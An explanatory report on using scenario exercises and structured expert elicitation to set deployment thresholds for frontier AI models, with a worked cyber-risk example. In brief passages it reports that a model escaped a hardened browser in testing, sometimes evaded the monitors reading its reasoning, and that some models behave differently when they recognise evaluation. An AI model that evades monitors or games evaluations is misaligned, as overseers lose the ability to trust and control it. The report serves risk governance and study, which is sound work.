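# Structured scenario exercises for setting deployment thresholds for frontier AI models

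## What are deployment thresholds, and why use scenario exercises to set them?

A deployment threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer may not release an AI model, or may release it only with stated safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or screening its users. This report covers thresholds for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. Scenario exercises are one source of evidence for setting these thresholds. They are planned sessions in which participants judge or act on a hypothetical situation while the organisers record their responses.

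OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a recent example of a threshold in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities at two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model earned a perfect score on a benchmark for writing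 exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). In an assessment led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. Crossing the highest threshold had changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and used automated monitors to watch for unauthorised actions. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. The remaining requests, about one in twelve, still face further layers of screening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers instructed it to. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of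 severe harm. Another company or a government might have judged otherwise from the same figures, because they do not establish how much help to an attacker is too much.

### Stages of deployment

Astra reached its users in steps, and a threshold can apply to some steps and not others. The first step is internal use by the developer's own staff and automated systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, although the most advanced systems are often used only internally for their first months. OpenAI's Critical level covers this stage because it requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans.

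Limited access opens a model to chosen organisations or vetted users. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. When the public gets access in this way, the model stays on the computers of the company that developed it, so the company can still monitor its use, tighten the safeguards or withdraw it.

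Open weights remove that option. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy, alter it and strip out its protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such a model. The same model might therefore be acceptable as a monitored service but not as a download. Meta accounts for this by assessing risk for the particular form of release it proposes.

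### Kinds of threshold

The simplest thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and places stricter duties on its provider. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a risky model with less computation, and many large models are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, therefore recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

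Capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, are the most common kind in company frameworks. A typical example is OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 would. This added help is called uplift, meaning the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, from having access to the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies.

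A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has few comparable thresholds. The developer Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm from low to very high, without figures, and Bengio and colleagues find that company frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Aviation regulators can draw on long accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but nobody has an equivalent record for frontier AI.

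Meta's framework instead starts from outcomes. It names a catastrophe to avoid, such as the spread of known medium-impact biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and then describes threat scenarios that could lead to it. In one, a small cell of such people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would help someone complete a scenario, so a hypothetical situation is already part of each threshold.

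A red line is a boundary that no safeguard can make acceptable to cross. For example, the Korean company Naver's framework rules out deploying any system that an assessment finds to be high-risk. Most capability thresholds are not red lines, because adequate safeguards can make crossing them acceptable. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds in sequence. The first is a capability that obliges the developer to add safeguards, and the second is a judgement on whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. For Astra, OpenAI defined the first in some detail, but the release decision depended on the second, which rested on the words "sufficiently minimize".

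Company frameworks with such thresholds date from 2023, when METR introduced the idea. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting of the release. Four more companies joined later, and twelve had published policies by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model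 has not yet reached. Companies are still revising their own thresholds. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Why tests cannot fix a threshold

Developers check models against capability thresholds mainly by testing them, and these tests have known faults. Some models now recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Models can also reach the maximum score on a benchmark. Once Astra had scored 100% on the exploit benchmark, the test could not measure any further improvement, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a second version from twenty more recent flaws. Better tests can fix such faults, but even a perfect test would leave two gaps between a score and a release limit.

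Test scores leave a factual gap because they measure what a model does under test conditions, while the harm that follows depends on much else. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a case in which criminal groups use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, and hold small firms' data to ransom. In the simplest estimate, the yearly loss is the number of groups, times the attacks each one attempts, times the share that succeed, times the loss per success. A test of malware-writing helps estimate the share of attacks that succeed and perhaps the number attempted. The rest depends on things like how many criminals adopt the tool and whether the firms keep backups. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds, used alone, mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely or unlikely. This makes it hard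 for a developer to explain why a given capability calls for one set of safeguards and not a stricter one.

Even a sound estimate of harm does not determine how much harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Two people can agree on that figure and still disagree about the release. Koessler and colleagues trace such disagreements to how people weigh harms against benefits, how much they count the downsides of safeguards, and how they handle uncertainty about all of these. Astra raised the first two issues, because security teams use the same flaw-finding ability to repair systems, and OpenAI expected its safeguards at launch to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

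Different people have to close the two gaps. A malware analyst can estimate how much time a model would save a criminal gang, but has no special standing to decide how many successful attacks a country should accept. Members of the public, or their representatives, have that standing but usually lack the knowledge to make the estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, says the acceptable balance of risk and benefit needs public discussion.

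In practice, facts and values mix, most visibly in the choice of baseline, which is the level of risk without the model. For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. Meta considers whether a model makes possible an outcome that nobody could reach with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. With a moving baseline like Meta's, each model in a series could add little enough risk to pass while the total risk climbs, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this problem but could hold back a careful company whose rivals have already released something similar. An expert estimating uplift has to accept one baseline or the other, and can't choose between them on technical knowledge alone.

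### Three families of exercise

Scenario exercises can address both gaps because a scenario specifies the details that a general question leaves open. Twenty specialists asked whether a model is dangerous may each picture a different attacker. When they all consider the same attacker, target, budget and set of safeguards, their answers and their reasons for disagreeing become comparable. A threshold needs the same precision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the standard that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it, and recommends starting from a small, defined number of scenarios.

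The exercises fall into three families, which differ in what the organisers put in and what they get out.

| Family | Usual participants | What goes in | What comes out | Gap addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation panel | Specialists in the field of harm, forecasters | A harmful scenario split into steps, often with a model's test results | Probabilities and quantities, with ranges and reasons | Factual |
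| Role-play exercise | Officials, company staff, emergency planners | A crisis that a facilitator reveals in stages | Decisions, their timing, and the events that triggered them | Mainly factual: how institutions would act |
| Deliberative meeting | Members of the public, regulators, affected groups | Briefings, options and their likely consequences | Preferences, conditions for acceptance, recorded disagreements | Value |

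In an estimation panel, experts may estimate an attacker's chance of success at each step with and without the model. The difference is the uplift. The organisers usually follow a formal procedure for collecting and combining the answers. Ziosi and colleagues think such expert estimates may be necessary where historical data are sparse or missing, especially for rare and very severe events. They add that researchers have barely explored how well the technique suits frontier AI.

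Role-play exercises produce few numbers, but they help expose the assumptions behind a written threshold: that somebody would notice when a model crossed it, that this person would have the authority to act, and that they would act in time. Participants in a deliberative meeting instead take the likely consequences largely as given and work out which they would accept, and on what conditions.

Published exercises of all three kinds mostly inform thresholds and seldom set them. They produce probabilities, disagreements and triggers for escalation, and someone else then sets the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists forecasting studies, expert workshops and tabletop exercises among the tools researchers use to work out how a model might lead to severe harm, well before any release decision. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the threat models behind the company's capability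 thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's own decision about how much risk to accept.

Scenario exercises inform deployment thresholds only indirectly, partly by design. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define a risk threshold, then use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. Deliberative meetings could help define the risk threshold, and estimation panels could help set the capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would not have companies base either step on a number alone. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that, and a company whose release depended on a single figure would have a reason to produce a low one.

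## How is a threshold workshop designed and run?

An estimate that could delay a release needs a procedure that outsiders can check. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for them to estimate the frequency from statistics alone. They use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining experts' estimates of quantities that nobody can measure directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its current practice in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). The procedure has ten steps, from defining the problem to a peer review that runs alongside all the others. Published AI workshops follow much the same order with fewer meetings.

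In one case, experts estimated how often nuclear reactors would lose coolant through broken pipes. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then used those estimates to choose the break size at which the requirements in a proposed emergency cooling rule would change. A workshop on AI deployment thresholds divides the work in the same way, with experts supplying the estimates and the decision-maker choosing the threshold.

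### Fixing the decision and the scenario

The organisers start by writing down who will use the estimates, what the options are, and which figure could change the choice. According to the NRC, a workshop is worth holding only if there is a decision to inform, the data are sparse or disputed, and the better decision justifies the cost. If the team could collect the data instead, it should. An AI developer can measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests, for instance, so it doesn't need to ask a panel.

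Suppose a developer wants to release a model with strong hacking skills, and a regulator requires the yearly probability of a catastrophe to stay below 2%. The workshop organisers define a catastrophe as a cyberattack that cuts electricity to a million people for at least a week. They then write a scenario that every expert will use.

| Element | What the experts read |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of eight people with ordinary programming skills and $200,000 |
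| Target | The control network of a regional electricity company |
| Defences | Two-step login, a small security team, and control systems separate from the office network |
| Time allowed | Six months from the start of planning |
| Access to the model | Paid accounts under false names, without the model's weights |
| Safeguards in force | Training to refuse attack requests, and monitoring that closes suspicious accounts |

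Finally, the experts estimate the probability that at least one such group succeeds in the year after release. Any line of the table can change their estimate. For example, an expert who assumes that the group has the model's weights will ignore the account monitoring. The experts also estimate the probability for a world without the model, so that the organisers can calculate the uplift.

Each extra variation in a scenario multiplies the number of estimates experts must make. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a ransomware scenario with ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of model ability, so every expert had to produce 50 best guesses, each with a range and written reasons. A common rule of thumb is about 20 questions a day, although Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no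 study that measures how longer sessions affect the answers. The NRC limits a session to three consecutive days because tired experts discuss the questions less, and less well. Organisers usually have to drop some questions, and the ones to keep are those that could change the decision.

### Wording the questions

"Will the model be able to break into a company's network?" is a bad question because experts may interpret it differently. One may take it to mean that the model succeeds at least once in many tries, and another that it succeeds reliably. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty, so the first expert would answer yes and the second no.

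A better version has a numerical answer: "In 100 separate attempts on the network described, each lasting up to 24 hours and without human help, how many times will the model gain administrator control?" The organisers can then define "once" as at least one success in 100 and "reliably" as at least 90. Which of these matters depends on the scenario. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, but one whom the defenders lock out after a failure needs the model to succeed reliably.

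The NRC considers reaching a shared understanding of the question probably the biggest challenge in the process. One of its panels had to estimate how likely a given condition was to lead to a given consequence, but several experts instead estimated how often the condition would occur. The organisers explained the difference at the start and repeated the explanation through two workshops, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the panel's leader had to leave that answer out. In another project, experts used "common cause failure", a standard term in their field, to mean several different things. Nobody had noticed during training or the individual interviews, because everyone thought they knew what it meant. An AI panel could easily have the same problem with "novice" and "access to the model".

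A pilot catches some of these problems. Before surveying 272 specialists on AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had six experts complete the questionnaire while explaining their reasoning aloud. This pilot led to revised definitions of severity.

### Choosing the panel

According to Hanea and colleagues, the average of a group's estimates becomes fairly stable with five to twelve people. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can dominate, and beyond twelve each new member adds little. The upper limit is lower when the group also holds discussions. The NRC found that workshops became harder to manage and less effective with more than six or seven experts making estimates.

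Those few seats have to cover several kinds of knowledge. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends biosecurity experts who can relate test scores to real-world help, weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence. The electricity panel would need someone who has run a control network and someone who has attacked one. Hanea and colleagues report that credentials and peer recommendations do not predict who makes good estimates under uncertainty, and they advise recruiting for diversity of knowledge, age and experience.

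Experts' conflicts of interest are harder to manage. The NRC asks candidates for a written statement of any real or apparent conflict. It excludes employees of the companies it regulates unless nobody else has their knowledge. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a developer's staff from an AI panel, although they know the model best. In the NRC's division of roles, "resource experts" present data and answer questions but make no estimates, "proponent experts" make and defend the estimates, and "technical integrators" combine them. A developer's engineer could therefore explain the test results as a resource expert and leave the estimates to others.

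A workshop's sponsors can also influence it. In one NRC project, sponsors who came to observe joined a technical argument, and the experts felt pressured. The NRC now suggests that observers save their comments for a set time at the end of the day. Hanea and colleagues also recommend that the facilitator and the analyst be neutral about the outcome, which is a reason not to give either job to a product manager.

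### Evidence and training

The evidence pack for an AI panel contains the scenario, the model's test results with their known faults, and any records of similar incidents. The NRC wants experts to have the pack at least a month before the first workshop. In one project they had two weeks, which was not enough time to read it properly.

However, the organisers should send the pack only after a first training session on bias. People tend to fix on the first number they see and adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 participants to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef and gave them past data only where it was public and needed to clarify a question. A developer's own risk estimate would be a powerful anchor in an AI pack, so the organisers have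 good reason to hold it back until the experts have given theirs.

Training also gives experts practice in expressing beliefs as probabilities, and very small probabilities cause the most difficulty. One nuclear panel had to estimate valve failures that happen about once in a hundred million hours. To give such figures some meaning, the facilitator showed the experts a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes. On another panel, some experts left blanks where they thought an event very unlikely but possible, and one said of such estimates, "I am not sure if it has any meaning." The panel's answers became more consistent after practice specifically with very low probabilities. Practice questions should resemble the real task. In one project, several experts did not bother to answer practice questions about results at the 2012 Olympics.

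This preparation matters more when there are few past incidents to learn from. A cybersecurity panel can consult decades of breach reports, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a biological panel has to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened. The belief that training helps still rests more on professional opinion than on evidence. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training improves estimates in structured expert workshops.

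### Private estimates and the four-step question

Each expert now answers alone and writes down the reasons. Private answers prevent a confident or senior colleague from setting the direction for everyone else. A widely used format has four parts, which Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, give in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
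2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the range from lowest to highest contains the true value?

The organisers might ask an expert on the electricity panel in what share of attempts the group gets from the office network into the control network. She gives a lowest value of 10%, a highest of 40% and a best estimate of 20%, and is 60% confident that her range contains the true value. Her colleagues will have chosen other confidence levels, so the organisers convert every range to a common level, often 80%. The usual method scales the distance between the best estimate and each limit in proportion to the confidence level. Her limits are 10 points below and 20 points above her best estimate. Multiplying these distances by 80/60 gives 13.3 and 26.7 points, so her range becomes 6.7% to 46.7%.

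The format comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which compared it with a three-part version where the organisers set the confidence level. Across three studies of health and ecology specialists, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research. Two of the studies suggested that the four-part format reduced overconfidence more than the three-part one. The estimated difference was moderate, but the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a large one.

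One likely reason for the improvement is the order of the questions. Someone who starts with a best guess anchors on it and sets the limits too close, so it helps to ask for the extremes first. The NRC also describes a check in which the interviewer asks the expert to imagine that the true value lies 10% or 15% beyond the stated limit and to explain how that could be. If the expert can think of a plausible explanation, they widen the range.

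Letting experts choose their own confidence level probably helps too. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites a 2007 experiment by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. People apparently adjust the width of a range too little when asked for a different confidence level. Experts may find it easier to give a range first and then judge how confident they are in it.

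The limits have a clear meaning for a frequency, such as the share of attempts that succeed, but are harder to interpret for the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe next year. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for them because thinking about extremes may improve the best estimate, but they would use only the best estimate in later calculations.

### Discussion and revision in the main protocols

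The main protocols agree on private first estimates and differ in what happens next.

The Delphi method dates from the 1950s. In its classic form, the experts never meet. After each round, they receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers converge, but Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found no settled definition of consensus. For single values, studies have used anything from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the answers mathematically. Delphi can handle groups far too large for a conversation, like the 272 specialists in the AI risk survey. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether language models could stand in for the experts.

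The IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) puts a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its use for AI. Each expert studies the whole risk model and makes a first set of estimates, giving reasons. The organisers collate these and steer the discussion towards the largest disagreements. The experts then receive a summary and estimate again. They don't have to agree or change their answers. The organisers combine the second set of estimates mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports that a workshop on a cybersecurity benchmark used the same procedure.

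The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) also begins with individual estimates, but the group then works towards a single answer. If the experts do not agree naturally, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. This approach helps when little is known and experts can learn from one another, but agreement can make the final range narrower than their real uncertainty.

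In Cooke's classical model, experts answer the real questions without discussing their estimates. They also answer 10 to 15 calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The final result gives more weight to experts who do better on the calibration questions, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate and informative ranges.

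| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback | Consensus, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | No chance to question one another directly |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Mathematical combination of the second estimates | Discussion makes the estimates less independent |
| SHELF | Discussion with a trained facilitator | One answer for the group | Pressure to agree can hide uncertainty |
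| Cooke's model | None needed | Average weighted by test performance | Good calibration questions are hard to find |

Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment comparing these protocols that was large enough to show which works best, so the choice depends on the purpose. Soares and colleagues consider consensus methods less suitable for finding out where more research would help, because they may conceal disagreements that research could settle. Disagreement also matters in a release decision, since a minority's warning may point to a safeguard that deserves another test. IDEA keeps such warnings visible and works online, which probably explains its popularity in AI risk studies.

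During discussion, the NRC has experts take turns presenting, which gives quieter members a chance to be heard. After each presentation, everyone spends two or three minutes silently noting where their own assumptions differ. On the electricity panel, this might reveal that only one expert expects the group in the scenario to get around the account monitoring. The aim is to find such differences and share evidence about them. In the IDEA studies that Hanea and colleagues reviewed, people mostly kept their first answers and changed them only when they heard a good reason.

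### Combining the estimates

Suppose that, after the second round, the five experts' best estimates of the yearly probability of a catastrophe are 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and that the regulator's limit is 2%.

| Rule | Result | Below the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (the sum divided by five) | 2.88% | No |
| Mean without the highest and lowest estimates | 1.43% | Yes |
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | Yes |
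| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.98% | Yes |

The choice between the mean and the median decides whether the model is released. The expert who said 10% contributes more than two-thirds of the mean, and if she lowered her estimate below 5.6%, the mean would pass. The median would stay at 1% even if she raised her estimate to 50%. But the median depends heavily on whose estimate falls in the middle. If the organisers had recruited a second expert who said 3% instead of the one who said 0.3%, the median would have been 3%.

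The mean suits a limit on rare, severe harm. If a decision-maker thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mean of their estimates is the probability of catastrophe, and expected losses rise in proportion to it. A credible warning of 10% then matters far more than whether an optimist says 0.1% or 0.3%. However, the experts may not be equally likely to be right. The NRC cites the researcher David Keith's warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. One pessimist in five gets a fifth of the weight only because the organisers happened to invite one pessimist and four others.

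The median better describes what a typical expert believes, and it protects the result from a misread question or a misplaced decimal point. This robustness is a drawback when setting a safety limit, because the median stays the same however far the highest estimates lie above it.

The geometric mean treats tenfold differences upwards and downwards alike, so it suits estimates that span several orders of magnitude. However, a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Research cited by the NRC found that geometric combination performed best when experts were independent and well calibrated, and did less well relative to a simple average as either condition weakened. Experts on frontier AI read many of the same papers and test results, so their independence is doubtful.

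Organisers can also weight the experts unequally. Hanea and colleagues would base unequal weights only on past performance at similar estimates, not on self-ratings, peers' ratings or citations.

Keeping the answers separate is sometimes better than combining them. If the expert who answered 10% expects the monitoring to fail, and the other four, whose answers average 1.1%, expect it to hold, the decision-maker learns more from those two figures than from the combined 2.88%. The separate figures show that the release decision depends on whether the monitoring holds, which the developer can test.

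The organisers should choose the rule for combining the experts' estimates before they see them. Otherwise, a developer could pick the median, for example, because it allowed the release. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues note that analysts rarely have evidence for choosing one simple average over another. In Cooke's model, the parties usually agree in advance to use whichever combination scores best on the calibration questions.

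### Reporting dissent

The report to the decision-maker should include each expert's estimate and reasons as well as the combined figure. The NRC also requires an explanation of the rule used to combine the estimates and of how outlying views affected the result, and a check on how those views would affect the decision. For the electricity panel, the report would state that four of the five estimates averaged 1.1%, that the fifth expert's estimate raised the mean above the limit, and why she gave it.

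Practice differs on whether to name the experts. The NRC attaches names to estimates, so that readers know where each figure came from and experts stand behind their views. The AI risk survey published its experts' comments without identifying them, and participants in the Great Barrier Reef study used code names. Anonymity may make it easier for experts to contradict a current or likely future employer. A panel can publish a list of its members without linking them to their estimates, but readers then cannot check whether the lowest estimates came from people with an interest in the release.

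The NRC also has its panels record how long their estimates should stay valid and what would make them out of date. Theft of the model's weights would make the electricity panel's estimates out of date, because the thieves could run the model without the account monitoring that four of the five experts had relied on.

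## How are expert estimates turned into a release limit and required safeguards?

The electricity panel estimated one probability for one AI model, and the regulator already had a 2% limit to compare it with. Developers also need rules written before a model exists. These rules must link test results to safeguards, because test results are what the developer will have when it decides. Workshop organisers can therefore ask experts for estimates at several levels of test performance, calculate the harm at each level, and find the level where the harm becomes too great.

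### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a decision-maker is willing to accept. A risk model then breaks a harmful scenario into steps and quantities that experts can estimate. It connects the tolerance to two things the developer can measure: how well the AI model performs on a set of dangerous tasks, and how well the safeguards work. Each resulting capability threshold is paired with a safeguard threshold, so if the AI model can solve certain tasks, its safeguards must reach a certain standard.

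Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the safeguards determine the third. Once the tolerance is set, a developer can calculate either how good its model's safeguards must be or how capable a model it may release with the safeguards it has. Campos and colleagues think that developers usually have to take the safeguards as given and limit capability, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. They think a developer that cannot reach the required standard should pause development.

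All of this requires a numerical risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer a limit on the yearly probability of a given loss. Where the loss is hard to quantify, they would limit the probability of a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework a score of 0% for both kinds of tolerance. That framework refers only to "severe public safety risks", which is too vague to calculate a capability threshold from.

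Koessler and colleagues advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which also requires risk models. A company would build models of a few key scenarios and look for the capabilities at which the estimated risk exceeds its risk threshold.

Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds helps a company treat different dangers consistently. If it sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately, it may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Measuring both in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates contradict if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it dislikes.

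### Building the risk model

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which maps how a hazard leads to harm, and risk estimation, which puts numbers on the map. Their organisation, SaferAI, turned this idea into a procedure with six steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out:

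1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose tests whose results say something about the factors.
5. Ask experts to estimate the factors at rising levels of test performance.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Each scenario joins a type of attacker to a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity, SaferAI's categories allowed 560 combinations. The team kept those that were plausible, had happened before, or gave AI a large role, and ended up with the nine it models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*. For deliberate misuse, each risk model multiplies the same four factors as the simple ransomware estimate by Ziosi and colleagues:

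**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success**

The number of actors and the number of attempts are separate because AI may draw in people who previously lacked the skill to attack, or let existing criminals attack more often. Organisers usually also break the probability of success down by attack step. If the attacker must complete every step, organisers multiply the probabilities, with experts estimating each one assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If the attacker needs only one of several routes, organisers calculate the chance that at least one works. For two independent routes that each work 30% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

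Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a particular test. However, each time organisers split a step, they have to guess which routes attackers will take. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any coherent attack. SaferAI stops splitting a step when choosing its sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

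The baseline comes from incident records and case studies, and an expert in the field then reviews it. SaferAI tested this review by giving one cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities with written reasons, after falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. He disagreed with all three. SaferAI had lowered the chance that attackers could collect a victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he did not expect this step to be much of an obstacle. For a step that SaferAI had raised from 50% to 85%, he suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer who knew that some of the figures might be false.

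SaferAI estimates the effect of AI using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experiments that compare people working with and without a model would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. The team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. It then asks experts to suppose that one of these is the hardest task a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate how likely a particular criminal group with full access to that model is to complete a particular step. The experts repeat the estimate for each harder task, and the organisers interpolate between the answers.

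Once this mapping exists, a new model needs only a test score, not a new panel. But experts have to infer a model's usefulness to a real criminal group from its ability to solve a hacking puzzle, and some of SaferAI's experts objected that the task they saw had little to do with the step they were estimating. One risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant area of harm, so SaferAI has experimented with using language models in place of experts.

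### A worked example

In this invented example, a hundred criminal groups each make two ransomware attempts a year on mid-sized companies. The group gets into the company's network in half of the attempts, gains administrator rights in 40% of those, and then reaches the backups in 25% of the remaining cases. The overall success rate is therefore 50% × 40% × 25%, or 5%. Ten of the 200 attempts succeed each year and cost $5 million each, so the baseline harm is $50 million a year. The tolerance for this scenario is $100 million a year.

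A panel of experts estimates the effect of AI models at three levels of test performance. They believe a model would help only with reaching the backups, so they leave the other factors unchanged.

| Capability | Chance of reaching the backups | Overall success | Successful attacks a year | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 25% | 5% | 10 | $50m |
| Level 1 | 30% | 6% | 12 | $60m |
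| Level 2 | 40% | 8% | 16 | $80m |
| Level 3 | 60% | 12% | 24 | $120m |

The capability threshold falls between levels 2 and 3. Harm reaches $100 million when 10% of attempts succeed, and drawing a straight line between the panel's estimates for the two levels puts that point halfway between them. But the panel made no estimate for the halfway point, so a cautious developer would require safeguards for any model that scores above level 2.

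Suppose the developer has a level 3 model, and safeguards keep some groups from getting its help. Those groups still succeed 5% of the time. If a share *s* of the groups can get the model's help, the expected harm is $50 million + $70 million × *s*. To stay within the tolerance, *s* must be no higher than 50/70, or about 71%, so the safeguards have to deny help to at least 29 of the 100 groups.

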